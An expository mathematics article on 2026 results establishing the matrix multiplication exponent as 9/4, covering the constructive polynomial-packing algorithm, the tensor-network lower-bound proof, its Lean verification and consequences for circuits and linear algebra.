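The proof by spectral points shows that fast algorithms exist but does not produce one. At the end of October, *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gave a proof that does. For every γ > 0, it provides an explicit identity like Strassen's seven products, but for far larger blocks. Applying this identity recursively multiplies n × n integer matrices with O(n^(9/4+γ)) integer operations.

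Pass starts from a cheaper way to multiply one polynomial A by many others. Let A have length a, and let P₁, …, P_{c+1} have length b. The goal is to find all c + 1 products AP₁, …, AP_{c+1} with only c polynomial multiplications. To do this, multiply A by the differences

E_j = P_j − zP_{j+1}, for j = 1, …, c,

where z is the variable of the polynomials. Now add up the results, with the j-th one shifted by z^(j−1). The intermediate terms cancel in pairs, as in a telescoping sum, and what remains is AP₁ − z^c·AP_{c+1}. If c is at least a + b − 1, the two remaining products don't overlap, so one can read off AP₁. The known product AE₁ = AP₁ − z·AP₂ then gives AP₂, the next one gives AP₃, and so on.

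This alone saves nothing, because although there is one multiplication fewer, each E_j has length b + 1 instead of b, and the c encoded polynomials together have at least as many coefficients as the c + 1 original ones. The saving comes from the gap between the two remaining products, AP₁ and z^c·AP_{c+1}. If c is at least a + 2b − 1, this gap contains at least b zero coefficients. We can then take another polynomial Q, of length a + b − 1, and add one coefficient of εQ to each E_j at position b, where ε is a formal parameter. This doesn't make the E_j longer, since they already reach that position. The telescoping sum now contains an extra term ε·z^b·AQ. The b middle coefficients of AQ fall in the gap, and dividing by ε recovers them. In the other outputs, the contributions of Q carry a factor ε and vanish when ε is set to 0. So c multiplications give c + 2 results, which is why Pass calls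 this a (c+2)-for-c packing. It generalises OpenAI's tripling degeneration, in which one multiplication gives three results. The additional result is of the same kind as the third product there, with an input and the output exchanged.

For a = b = L and c = 3L, the number of results is 1 + 2/c times the number of multiplications, while the polynomials become longer by a factor of 1 + 3/c. Using polynomials in many variables and applying the packing in each variable separately amplifies this small gain. With 2d variables, the gain in the number of results is (1 + 2/c)^(2d), apart from a factor of at most d + 1 lost because Pass throws away results of the wrong type.

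So far all the products share the left factor A, and Pass needs a substitute for OpenAI's separation step. To handle w different left factors A₀, …, A_{w−1}, Pass combines them into one polynomial A(ξ) in a new variable, with A(i) = A_i, and places the right factors that go with A_i at the points i + εj. The points are distinct, so the right factors can be chosen freely, but the left factor at each point is still A_i up to multiples of ε. Interpolation then takes 2w − 1 runs of the packing, so w independent results take about 2w runs, as in the separation step.

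The exponent follows from a short calculation. Each step of the recursion replaces a product of large matrices by products of smaller matrices, whose entries are longer polynomials. Combining three versions of the packing shrinks all three matrix dimensions at once, each by about (1 + 2/c)^(2d), and brings the number of variables to 6d. Two steps lengthen both polynomials by a factor of about 1 + 3/c. When the polynomials have reached length L in each variable, computing their products takes about L^(6d) multiplications. So every pair of steps multiplies the cost by (1 + 3/c)^(6d) and the size of the matrices by (1 + 2/c)^(4d), and the exponent is the ratio of the logarithms:

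(3/2) · log(1 + 3/c) / log(1 + 2/c).

As c grows, the ratio of the two logarithms tends to 3/2, so the exponent tends to (3/2)(3/2) = 9/4. Pass's exact formula has c − 1 in place of the first c. At c = 2 it gives exponent 3, which is no better than the standard algorithm. At c = 10 it gives 2.367, which is below the record of August 2026, and at c = 100 it gives about 2.261.

The algorithm is not practical, because getting close to these values takes many variables and many rounds. Pass calls it "galactic", a term computer scientists use for methods that are faster only on inputs far larger than anyone will ever have. The construction is still valuable because it is self-contained, needs neither spectral points nor complex numbers, and shows where every factor of the exponent comes from.

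### Other proofs and other fields

Three days before Pass, Shpilka (2026) also gave a constructive proof in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) may give the simplest account. It replaces the spectral points with a single quantity, a variant of the "value" that Coppersmith and Winograd assigned to tensors in 1990. Roughly, this quantity measures how much matrix multiplication one can extract, per copy, from high powers of a tensor after combining all six orderings of its legs. The extraction may use additional matrix products, but their contribution is deducted afterwards. This value satisfies the same separation, concavity and tripling inequalities as a spectral point and is symmetric by construction, so the proof needs only the simple symmetric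 case of the growth argument. The value of P(a,a), raised to the power 3/ω, is at least a^(4/3) and at most (2a − 1)^(3/ω), so 4/3 ≤ 3/ω. Doğan and colleagues report that Yuval Filmus also found a proof without spectral points, using the classical version of the value.

Li's account is instead meant to isolate what was new. It treats the untwisting lemma as a general tool for tensors that share a leg, with polynomial multiplication as one application. Li also points out that the lemma follows from an asymmetric use of Strassen's laser method, so it seems that someone could have found it decades ago, though that is easy to say in hindsight.

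OpenAI's preprint proves the bound over the complex numbers, and others extended it to every field. On 7 October, the day after the release, Sela Navot, Kunal Marwaha, and Amanov and colleagues each published a computer-checked proof in Lean for all fields. Houxi Lü followed on 12 October with a paper that improves the separation step so that it works in any characteristic. Over the complex numbers, one can derive the concavity degeneration from the representation theory of 2 × 2 matrices of determinant 1, but the decomposition this uses can fail over fields in which 1 + 1 = 0. The argument with the pairs (−tp, p) works over every field. Amanov and colleagues note that they used language models to understand OpenAI's proofs and to find the generalisations.

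### Rectangular matrices

The same method also gives bounds for matrices that are not square. Let ω(a,b,c) be the exponent for multiplying an n^a × n^b matrix by an n^b × n^c matrix, so that ω = ω(1,1,1). The order of a, b and c makes no difference, so suppose a ≥ b ≥ c. Przemysław Uznański derived the following bounds in characteristic zero on 11 October, and Amanov and colleagues prove them over every field:

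- If c(a + b) ≤ ab, then ω(a,b,c) = a + b.
- Otherwise, ω(a,b,c) ≤ (ab + bc + ca)² / (4abc).

The value a + b in the first case is the best possible, because the largest of the three matrices has n^(a+b) entries.

Both bounds come from one inequality. Repeating the growth argument with lengths in the proportion x₁ : x₂ : x₃, instead of equal lengths, shows that every spectral point satisfies

p₁x₂x₃ + p₂x₁x₃ + p₃x₁x₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² / 4

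for all nonnegative x₁, x₂ and x₃. Setting all three to 1 gives p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≤ 9/4 again. By Strassen's theory ω(a,b,c) is the largest value of ap₂ + bp₃ + cp₁, and the choice x₁ = ab, x₂ = bc, x₃ = ca turns the left side into abc times this quantity. Dividing by abc gives the formula.

The most useful case is the product of an n × n^k matrix and an n^k × n matrix. Its exponent is exactly 2 for all k up to 1/2, and at most 1 + k + 1/(4k) for larger k, a bound that reaches 9/4 at k = 1. Before 2026, the laser method had established exponent 2 only for k up to 0.321334, and OpenAI's September preprint had raised this to 0.465. For example, when k = 1/2 and n is a million, the matrices are 1,000,000 × 1,000 and 1,000 × 1,000,000. Their product has 10¹² entries, and the schoolbook method takes 10¹⁵ multiplications. For matrices of this shape, the number of operations now grows hardly faster than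 the number of entries in the product, even though each entry is a sum of √n products.

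## Why no algorithm can beat exponent 9/4

The polynomial method cannot get below 9/4, but until November 2026 it was possible that another method could. OpenAI ruled that out on 24 November in a 111-page preprint, *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, whose main theorem is that ω = 9/4 over every field. Maier reports that the preprint also gives a lower bound for each matrix size. For every n ≥ 2, any circuit that multiplies two n × n matrices needs at least ⌈n^(9/4)/2⌉ multiplications and divisions in total, even if additions are not counted, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

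OpenAI's proof works indirectly, through a problem that does not involve matrices. The problem, called element distinctness, is to decide whether all the words in a list are different. If some algorithm beat 9/4, it could be used to shrink a certain kind of device for element distinctness repeatedly, until the device was smaller than a separate theorem allows. This contradiction rules out such an algorithm.

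### What the theorem means for a single size

If n × n matrix multiplication has border rank at most r, then n^ω ≤ r. This result goes back to Dario Bini, and *Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) gives a proof. The proof uses the usual recursion, and the extra work of making an approximate identity exact does not change the exponent. Since ω = 9/4, the border rank is at least n^(9/4) for every n.

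The second step extends the bound from border rank to circuits. A gate in a general circuit may multiply two quantities that mix entries of A and B, such as (α + β)(α′ + β′), where α and α′ are linear in A while β and β′ are linear in B. Every term in the matrix product has one factor from each matrix, so only αβ′ and α′β can contribute to it. One gate therefore contributes at most two of the products counted in the rank. The same limit applies to divisions, which can be expanded into power series, keeping only the terms of degree two. A circuit with L multiplications and divisions thus gives a rank of at most 2L, so L is at least n^(9/4)/2.

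The bound n^(9/4) is weak for small matrices. At n = 2 it is about 4.8, while the true border rank is 7. It overtakes the older border rank bound of roughly 2n² at n = 16 and the older rank bound of roughly 3n² at n = 81. At n = 1000 it is about 5.6 million, nearly three times the border rank bound of 1,999,989 known since 2016.

Bini's step also implies that the theorem rules out any identity for multiplying m × m matrices with fewer than m^(9/4) products, for every m, because applying such an identity recursively would push ω below 9/4. For m = 16 the threshold is exactly 512, so no scheme multiplies 16 × 16 matrices with 511 products. Strassen's method uses 2,401. This is a convenient starting point for a proof by contradiction, because assuming that some algorithm beats 9/4 amounts to assuming that one such finite identity exists, and that identity can then be used elsewhere in the proof.

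### Networks with three edges at each vertex

The devices in OpenAI's proof are trivalent tensor networks. A tensor network is a graph with a tensor at each vertex. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (2026) describes the Boolean kind, in which each edge stands for a bit and each vertex has a weight that depends only on the bits of its own edges. Some edges are attached to a vertex at only one end and hold the input. To evaluate the network, one fixes the input bits, multiplies all the weights for each assignment of bits to the remaining edges, and adds up the products. "Trivalent" means that no vertex has more than three edges, so each weight is a table of at most eight field elements. The size of a network is its number of vertices.

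For example, this network with three vertices tests whether two words of two bits, u₁u₂ and v₁v₂, are different:

- The first vertex has edges u₁, v₁ and d₁. Its weight is 1 if d₁ correctly records whether u₁ and v₁ differ, and 0 otherwise.
- The second vertex does the same for u₂, v₂ and d₂.
- The third vertex has edges d₁ and d₂. Its weight is 0 if both are 0, and 1 otherwise.

For the words 10 and 11, the first two weights are 0 unless d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 1. The third weight is then 1, so the sum has one nonzero term and the network has value 1. For two equal words, d₁ and d₂ must both be 0, and the value is 0.

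Any Boolean circuit can be turned into a network in this way. Each gate with two inputs becomes a vertex with three edges, and the vertex has weight 1 if the output bit is correct for the two input bits. A circuit may use one intermediate result many times, but an edge has only two ends, so the network duplicates bits with copy vertices, which have three edges and weight 1 if all three bits agree. A circuit with s gates has 2s gate inputs in total, so about 2s copy vertices are enough. Go Check Yourself proved in Lean that a circuit with n inputs and s gates becomes a network with at most n + 3s + 2 vertices.

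Networks can do more than circuits because they sum over all assignments. Suppose some of the inner edges hold two positions i and j in a list of words. A selector fetches the ith and jth words, and the final vertices give weight 1 if i < j and the two words are equal, and 0 otherwise. Summed over all i and j, the network's value is the number of equal pairs in the list. Fetching a word takes a number of gates proportional to the length of the list, so the network's size is proportional to its input even though it counts over all pairs. Over the rational numbers, its value is 0 exactly when the words are distinct. The test needed here must instead have value 1 for a list of distinct words and 0 for any list with a repetition, which the count of pairs does not provide. Still, the example shows that a lower bound for networks is stronger than the same lower bound for circuits, and presumably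 harder to prove.

### Sorting as a test of distinctness

The lists in the proof contain 2^w words of 2w bits each, so the input has n = 2w · 2^w bits. With w = 10, there are 1,024 words of 20 bits, or 20,480 bits. The 1,024 words form 523,776 pairs, and there are 1,048,576 possible words. A random list therefore contains about 0.5 pairs of equal words on average, so guessing either answer would often be wrong.

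The obvious test compares every pair of words. Go Check Yourself built a circuit of this type in Lean, with at most 4n² gates, to confirm that the lower bound applies to circuits that exist. A better test sorts the list first, which puts equal words next to each other, so it only has to compare neighbours.

A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparators. Each comparator takes the words in two given positions and puts the smaller one first. Four words need five comparators, on positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, then 2 and 3. The list 11, 2, 11, 7 becomes 2, 11, 7, 11 after the first two comparators. The next two change nothing, and the last gives 2, 7, 11, 11. Comparing neighbours then finds the repeated 11. The positions do not depend on the data, so one can wire a sorting network directly into a circuit and from there into a trivalent tensor network.

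A design Ken Batcher published in 1968 sorts 1,024 words with 24,063 comparators, far fewer than the half million pairs of words. The best designs known for very long lists sort N words with a constant times N log N comparators, which here is a constant times 2^w · w. Each comparator handles words of 2w bits, so it needs a number of vertices proportional to w. The total is of order 2^w · w², or n · w, so the test uses on the order of w vertices for each bit of the input.

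### The lower bound for lists of words

OpenAI proved in the second section of the preprint that the number of vertices per input bit must grow at least as fast as a fixed power of the word length w, so it cannot be reduced from w to a constant. Specifically, there is a number η > 0 such that, for all large enough w, every trivalent network that tests a list has more than n · w^η vertices.

The bound also covers networks that test many lists at once, and the rest of the proof depends on this. There is no general rule that testing t lists takes t times as much work as testing one. Schönhage's two unrelated products together have border rank 17 instead of 25, and a network for many lists could likewise share work between the lists. OpenAI proved that sharing cannot bring the work per input bit below a fixed power of w, however many lists there are.

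The proof of this bound, which is a statement about lists of words, is by contradiction. In the preprint, it relies on two companion preprints that OpenAI released the same day, but the Lean version contains the whole argument. Go Check Yourself counts 168,333 lines in the files needed for the bound, about two thirds of the 257,771 lines in the full machine-checked proof that ω = 9/4.

A key step in the code is named "Diagonal.hard_of_resists", which suggests a diagonal argument. In complexity theory, such arguments construct an artificial task on which every device in some class fails at least once, then transfer its difficulty to a natural task. The step assumes that the bound fails for every positive η and derives a contradiction, which shows that a suitable η exists without computing it. The code defines η as one fifteenth of another constant, σ, but gives no numerical value for η.

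### What matrix multiplication has to do with networks

In the matrix multiplication tensor, the entries of the three matrices have the index pairs ij, jk and ki, so each index belongs to two legs. In a network, an index shared by two places is an edge between them. When the matrices have side 2^k, each index consists of k bits, so the tensor ⟨2^k,2^k,2^k⟩ is a network with no vertices, in which k edges join each pair of legs to form a triangle.

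The unit tensor ⟨2⟩ is a single copy vertex, whose three edges carry the same bit. Its entries are 1 where the three bits are all 0 or all 1, and 0 elsewhere. It is shaped like a tripod, with one arm for each leg of the tensor. Placing s copy vertices side by side gives ⟨2^s⟩, which represents 2^s separate multiplications.

An algorithm that multiplies matrices of side 2^k with 2^s products turns ⟨2^s⟩ into ⟨2^k,2^k,2^k⟩ by linear maps on the three legs. In pictures, it makes k triangles out of s tripods. The exponent ω is the number of tripods needed per triangle when one makes many triangles together. Strassen's algorithm uses about 2.807 tripods per triangle, and October's algorithm comes as close as one likes to 2.25.

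We test many lists at once because the kind of savings that fast matrix multiplication offers appears only in high tensor powers. If we put t copies of a network side by side and bundle together the t edges that occupy the same position, the graph keeps its shape, but the tensor T at each vertex becomes its tth tensor power.

A smaller ω also gives better bounds for tensors that have no connection to matrices. Strassen proved that every n × n × n tensor has asymptotic rank at most n^(2ω/3), and Orzel, Seppelt and Wang have given a proof in terms of graphs. There is also a short direct proof. Each output of such a tensor T is a linear combination of the n² products of an entry of the first input vector with an entry of the second. Multiplying a column by a row computes these products, so T is a restriction of ⟨n,1,n⟩. Exchanging the roles of the three legs shows that T is also a restriction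 of ⟨n,n,1⟩ and of ⟨1,n,n⟩. Taking the tensor product of the three restrictions shows that T ⊗ T ⊗ T is a restriction of ⟨n²,n²,n²⟩, which has asymptotic rank n^(2ω). The asymptotic rank of T is therefore at most the cube root of this, n^(2ω/3). This bound is n² at ω = 3 and n^1.5 at ω = 9/4, and any further reduction of ω would lower it again.

This applies to any piece of a network that three bundles of k edges connect to the rest. However complicated its inside, the piece is a tensor with sides of length 2^k, and in bulk it needs at most 2^(2ωk/3) multiplications. A faster algorithm for multiplying matrices would therefore lower this bound, even in a network that only sorts and compares words. The bound alone does not give OpenAI's compression, because rank counts multiplications while the lower bound counts vertices, and the linear maps on the legs would need vertices of their own. The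 hard part of the proof is turning the saving in multiplications into a smaller network.

### The triangle and the tripod

The argument for the lower bound is geometric. According to Maier, the preprint assigns each tensor a number that behaves like a distance between the locations of shared indices. The three shared indices of matrix multiplication form a triangle, and the critical configuration is a tripod with three equal arms, which gives the ratio 9/4.

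One can calculate this ratio from the inequality for spectral points in the previous section. Every spectral point has value 2 on ⟨2⟩, so a copy vertex has value 1 on a base-2 logarithmic scale. On the same scale, the three sides of the triangle, for one bit each, have values p₁, p₂ and p₃, and ω is their largest possible sum.

The polynomial method gave the restriction

p₁x₂x₃ + p₂x₁x₃ + p₃x₁x₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² / 4

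for all nonnegative x₁, x₂ and x₃. Multiplying by 4 and collecting terms turns it into

x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + 2(1 − 2p₃)x₁x₂ + 2(1 − 2p₂)x₁x₃ + 2(1 − 2p₁)x₂x₃ ≥ 0.

The left side looks like the squared length of a sum of three vectors, and it is one if the prices are squared distances on a sphere. To see this, put the three legs of the tensor at three points on a sphere of radius 1/2, and let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the arms from the centre to these points. Let p₃ be the squared distance between the first two points, and similarly for the others. Since each arm has length 1/2,

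p₃ = |a₁ − a₂|² = 1/2 − 2a₁·a₂,

so 4a₁·a₂ = 1 − 2p₃. The left side of the inequality is then 4|x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + x₃a₃|², which is never negative. Every triangle on this sphere therefore gives prices that satisfy the restriction.

The diameter of the sphere is 1, which matches the price of a copy vertex. It remains to find the triangle with the largest sum of squared sides. Expanding the squares gives

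p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 3(|a₁|² + |a₂|² + |a₃|²) − |a₁ + a₂ + a₃|² = 9/4 − |a₁ + a₂ + a₃|².

The sum is at most 9/4, with equality exactly when the three arms balance. Three arms of equal length balance only if they lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If the arms have length r, each squared side is then 3r², and the three add up to 9r². Dividing by the squared diameter, 4r², gives 9/4.

| Position of the three points | Squared sides | Sum |
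|---|---|---|
| Two together, the third opposite | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Two opposite, the third halfway between | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 2 |
| Equally spaced on a great circle | 3/4, 3/4, 3/4 | 9/4 |

The first row is a well-known spectral point, the rank of the ordinary matrix formed by merging two legs of a tensor. Whenever two of the points are opposite each other, their arms cancel and the sum is exactly 2. If ω were 2, no spectral point would correspond to a triangle with a sum above 2. The October inequality allowed such triangles but did not show that any occurs. The November theorem shows that the one in the last row does.

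The restriction also determines p₁, p₂ and p₃ for any spectral point that attains 9/4. For such a point, the restriction is an equality at x₁ = x₂ = x₃ = 1. It must still hold when x₁ increases or decreases slightly, so p₂ + p₃ = 3/2. The same argument applies to the other two pairs, so p₁ = p₂ = p₃ = 3/4. Strassen's duality implies that a spectral point with these values exists, but the proof is by contradiction and gives no formula for it.

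The same geometry accounts for rectangular matrices. If the three sides have weights a ≥ b ≥ c, the arms carry masses that can differ. The masses can balance if none exceeds the sum of the other two, that is, if c(a + b) ≥ ab, and the maximum is then (ab + bc + ca)²/(4abc). If one mass is heavier than the other two combined, the best position has the other two points together on the opposite side, and the maximum is a + b. These maxima match the two cases of the formula from October, including the point where it switches between them.

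### Where the contradiction arises

Suppose now that ω were smaller than 9/4, say 9/4 − δ. The assumed algorithm would then sell triangles for fewer tripods than the balanced configuration allows, and OpenAI's proof converts the difference into smaller networks:

1. The sorting network gives a trivalent network that tests a list at a cost of about w vertices per input bit.
2. For a large batch of lists, the assumed algorithm compresses this network into one that does the same job with fewer vertices per list.
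3. The result is again a trivalent network for testing lists, so one can compress it in turn.
4. After enough rounds, the cost per input bit is below w^η, which contradicts the lower bound for many lists.

Neither δ nor η has to be large. Suppose each round reduced the exponent of w by 10%. The work per bit would fall from w to w^0.9, then to w^0.81, and after 44 rounds it would be below w^0.01. A smaller η only means more rounds, so a lower bound with an unknown and possibly tiny η is enough to determine ω exactly. The argument has to stop at 9/4 because the assumed algorithm no longer has any advantage to pass on there.

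OpenAI's proof also avoids the limits of rank methods, which try to show directly that a given tensor has high rank and cannot prove lower bounds above 8n² for n × n matrices. The proof instead assumes that the matrix multiplication tensor has low rank and shows that this would contradict the hardness of element distinctness.

Most of the 111 pages deal with the second step. The tools Maier names for it are special "sphere tensors", sorting, and table lookup inside tensor networks. The sphere tensors bring the geometry of prices into the construction and are presumably named after the sphere in the calculation above.

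A function of k bits has only 2^k possible inputs, so a computation that needs it far more often than that can save work by computing every value once and looking up the answers in a table. Such repetition is likely in a large batch of lists. Lookup is harder in a network than in a computer, because the wiring is fixed and there is no memory to address. The standard solution is to sort the requests together with the table entries, so that each request ends up next to its answer, copy the answers across, and sort everything back. The proof therefore uses sorting for lookup as well as to provide the first network.

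Few people can yet claim to understand this step in detail. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026), citing an article in New Scientist, reports that Or Zamir, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, called the preprint "poorly written, long and obfuscated". The theorem is secure, since the Lean proof covers the exponent over every field. But there is still no short explanation of the compression, like those that several groups wrote for the October algorithm within weeks.

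### A lower bound for ordinary circuits

Zamir and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed that the preprint contains a second result, a lower bound for Boolean circuits, which some complexity theorists may value more than the first. Boolean circuits are a special case of trivalent networks, so the lower bound for networks also applies to circuits. The preprint includes the translation between the two, but OpenAI had not drawn attention to this consequence. New Scientist reported the second result on 4 December.

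A circuit with s gates that tests one list becomes a network with at most n + 3s + 2 vertices. This number must exceed n · w^η, so s is larger than (n · w^η − n − 2)/3. The number of input bits is n = 2w · 2^w, so w is at least half of log₂ n, and the circuit needs at least a constant times n(log n)^η gates. Go Check Yourself proved a version of this bound in Lean, with slightly different constants. Sorting gives circuits of size about n log n, so the smallest possible circuit size lies between n(log n)^η and n log n, up to constant factors.

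For half a century, no one had been able to prove a bound that grows faster than n. A counting argument easily shows that hard functions exist. Each gate in a circuit with s gates performs one of 16 operations on two of at most n + s available bits, so there are at most (16(n + s)²)^s such circuits. There are 2^(2^n) functions of n bits. Unless s is close to 2^n/n, there are far fewer circuits than functions, so nearly every function needs a circuit of about that size. But the argument does not identify any of these functions. For explicit problems, which people can describe and would want to solve, all known lower bounds for general circuits were a constant times n.

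This was embarrassing because complexity theorists hoped to use circuits to prove P ≠ NP. Every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time has circuits of polynomial size, so it would be enough to find one problem in NP whose circuits must grow faster than every power of n. Researchers have pursued this plan since the 1970s and have proved strong lower bounds for restricted circuits. These bounds are exponential for circuits without negation and for circuits of bounded depth, and nearly n³ for formulas, in which no gate's output is used twice. For element distinctness itself, circuits made only of comparators on single bits need on the order of (n/log n)^(3/2) comparators. For unrestricted circuits, nobody could prove even that some explicit problem needs more than a fixed multiple of n gates.

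Element distinctness was a natural candidate for a superlinear circuit bound because an algorithm that can only compare whole words needs about N log N comparisons for N words. But circuits can operate on individual bits in arbitrary ways, and every attempt to extend the argument to them failed for this reason. Faisal traces the lack of a superlinear circuit bound for the problem back to the early 1970s.

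The new bound grows only slightly faster than linear. If η were 0.01, the factor (log₂ n)^η would be only 1.05 for an input of 2^100 bits, and it would reach 2 when log₂ n is 2^100. The proof gives no value for η, so nobody can say at what input size the bound overtakes the older linear ones. It is important because it is the first of its kind. Zamir illustrated this by saying that someone who gave a proof of P ≠ NP a 1 per cent chance the day before might now say 5 per cent. The day after the preprint appeared, before the circuit bound was known, Aaronson went further and wrote that he now felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

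The proof gives a superlinear bound on Boolean circuits for comparing words but, as Bill Gasarch notes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), none for multiplying matrices. The theorem about ω applies to circuits that compute the entries of the product as exact polynomials. A Boolean circuit only has to get the right values on zeros and ones, where x² and x are the same, so it can use polynomials that an arithmetic circuit cannot. Gasarch expects that Boolean circuits for matrix multiplication also need on the order of n^(9/4) gates. He thinks the sensible bet is that a proof will take a long time, though after this autumn he suggests waiting 35 days.

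## What the theorem covers and what it changes for algorithms

The theorem concerns arithmetic circuits, which its Lean version defines precisely, so it does not cover Boolean circuits. OpenAI put the formal statement in a short file separate from the proof. According to Maier, who read it, the file defines an algorithm as a straight-line program, an arithmetic circuit that can add, subtract and multiply but not divide. Every output must equal the corresponding entry of the matrix product as a polynomial in the inputs. The theorem states that the exponent of such programs is 9/4 over every field.

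The formal proof also covers rectangular matrices and shows that the upper bounds from October are exact. For example, the product of an n × n^k matrix and an n^k × n matrix has an exponent above 2 whenever k exceeds 1/2. If ω were 2, the exponent would be 2 for all k up to 1.

### What the computer checked

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether the statement means what it should. Lean code written by AI needs further tests, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains. As of mid-November, nobody had run these tests systematically on OpenAI's October release of 722 papers, about 45 per cent of which came with Lean code.

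By 5 December, Go Check Yourself had done much of this work for the proof that ω = 9/4. Its team compiled the proof's 592 modules from source, on top of Lean's standard library of mathematics and without running any of OpenAI's build scripts. The code contains no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It assumes only Lean's three standard axioms, which are the axiom of choice and two technical rules about equality. Two separate programs, leanchecker (written in C++) and nanoda (written in Rust), then accepted the proof.

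The second checker is a sensible precaution. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's proof checker. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that a week-old version of nanoda had accepted it too, because of an unrelated bug. Developers had fixed both bugs by 1 August, almost four months before OpenAI released its proof.

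### Circuits that divide

The Lean version does not cover two statements in the preprint, so only the written proof supports them. The preprint allows circuits to use division, and it gives a lower bound for each fixed n, which is the bound of ⌈n^(9/4)/2⌉ multiplications and divisions from the previous section.

Division is more powerful than it looks. The identity

x² = 1/(1/x − 1/(x + 1)) − x

computes a square without a single multiplication, and xy is half of (x + y)² − x² − y². Over the rational numbers, a circuit could therefore multiply two matrices using only additions, subtractions and divisions. A lower bound that ignored division would leave a real gap.

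Strassen closed most of this gap in 1973, when he showed how to remove divisions from a circuit over an infinite field without changing the exponent. For matrix multiplication, the procedure has four steps:

1. Choose two particular matrices C and D such that the circuit never divides by zero when they are its inputs. Over an infinite field they exist, because finitely many nonzero polynomials cannot between them vanish at every point.
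2. Write the inputs as C + X and D + Y, where the entries of X and Y are new variables. Every divisor now has a nonzero constant term, so one can expand every quotient as a power series, using 1/(1 − u) = 1 + u + u² + …
3. Split each quantity q in the circuit into its constant part q₀, its linear part q₁ and its quadratic part q₂, and discard everything of higher degree.
4. Read off the quadratic parts of the outputs. Since (C + X)(D + Y) = CD + CY + XD + XY, they are exactly the entries of XY.

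The new circuit works only with these parts. For a quotient q = a/b they are

q₁ = (a₁ − q₀b₁)/b₀ and q₂ = (a₂ − q₀b₂ − q₁b₁)/b₀.

Here q₀ and b₀ are fixed numbers that one can compute in advance, so dividing by b₀ is multiplying by a constant. Eight operations replace the division, and eight also suffice for a multiplication. The new circuit is therefore at most eight times as large as the old one, and the exponent does not change. Only one of the eight operations, q₁b₁, multiplies two quantities that depend on the inputs, so the bound for fixed n can treat multiplications and divisions alike.

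A finite field may have too few elements for the first step, but a circuit over a small field is also a circuit over every larger field containing it, and the theorem holds there too. The bound for each fixed n then follows from ω = 9/4 by Bini's recursion and the factor of two from the previous section. So anyone who accepts the machine-checked theorem needs only short classical arguments for the rest, not the 111 pages.

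### What arithmetic circuits leave out

Restricting algorithms to field operations rules out some things that every computer can do, such as reading the digits of a number. An algorithm that can read digits can multiply two n × n matrices with n² multiplications. For example, to find the inner product of (1, 2) and (3, 4), it can encode the first vector as 1 + 2·100 = 201 and the second, in reverse, as 4 + 3·100 = 304. Their product is 61,104, and its thousands and hundreds digits give the answer, 1·3 + 2·4 = 11. With enough padding between the entries, one multiplication of long numbers gives the inner product of two vectors of any length, and the matrix product consists of n² inner products.

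This trick doesn't reduce the total work, since each number has at least n digits and the computer still handles about n³ digits. But it uses fewer than n^(9/4) operations if each operation counts as one regardless of the numbers' length. A bound on field operations therefore does not automatically apply to bit operations.

The theorem also leaves open how fast one can multiply Boolean matrices, where AND replaces multiplication and OR replaces addition. One way is to multiply the matrices as integers and check which entries are nonzero, which takes about n^(9/4) operations. An algorithm need not work this way, but the known methods that avoid algebra are much slower. *Combinatorial Boolean Matrix Multiplication in n³/2^Ω(√log n) Time* (2026) gives an algorithm that improves on n³ by more than any fixed power of log n, but by less than any fixed power of n.

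The theorem changes little on real hardware. For n = 1024, the schoolbook method uses about 1.07 billion multiplications, and Strassen's method with full recursion uses 282 million. The new lower bound is about 3 million, so the theorem leaves plenty of room for practical improvements at this size. OpenAI's October proof doesn't provide any, because it yields "no competitive finite matrix size" (*What the Machine Invented*, 2026). The speed of a real program also depends on how it moves data through memory and between processors, which the theorem doesn't account for.

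### Linear algebra

Matrix inversion and LUP decomposition, the form of Gaussian elimination that computers use, both reduce to matrix multiplication (recalled in Nogler, Totschnig and Vassilevska Williams, 2026, *Asteroidal Triples and Friends in (Likely Necessary) Matrix Multiplication Time*). To invert a matrix with blocks P and Q in the top row and R and S in the bottom row, an algorithm inverts the two half-size matrices P and S − RP⁻¹Q and performs a fixed number of block multiplications. Applied recursively, this method takes about as many operations as one large matrix product. Both half-size matrices must be invertible at every level. They are when the entries are independent variables, but they may not be for a particular matrix of numbers, and the algorithm then has to swap rows.

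October's algorithm thus reduced the exponent of these problems to 9/4. A matching lower bound requires a reduction in the other direction. For inversion, take the 3n × 3n matrix with block rows

(I, A, 0), (0, I, B) and (0, 0, I).

The matrix with block rows (I, A, 0), (0, I, B) and (0, 0, I) has an inverse with block rows (I, −A, AB), (0, I, −B) and (0, 0, I), so inverting it gives AB in the top right corner for all A and B. An inversion circuit might divide by an entry that is zero in this matrix, but expanding around a more general matrix avoids that, as in Strassen's removal of divisions. Inverting an N × N matrix therefore takes at least about N^(9/4)/24 multiplications and divisions. Since the entries of an inverse are not polynomials, every inversion circuit has to divide, and a lower bound for circuits without division would not have been enough.

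The determinant also has exponent exactly 9/4, even though it is a single number. The lower bound follows from a theorem of Walter Baur and Strassen, which turns any circuit that computes a polynomial f into one at most about five times as large that computes f and all its partial derivatives. The new circuit goes through the old one backwards and applies the chain rule at each step. The partial derivatives of the determinant are the cofactors, and dividing them by the determinant gives the entries of the inverse. A fast circuit for the determinant would therefore give a fast circuit for the inverse, so the determinant cannot have a smaller exponent than the inverse.

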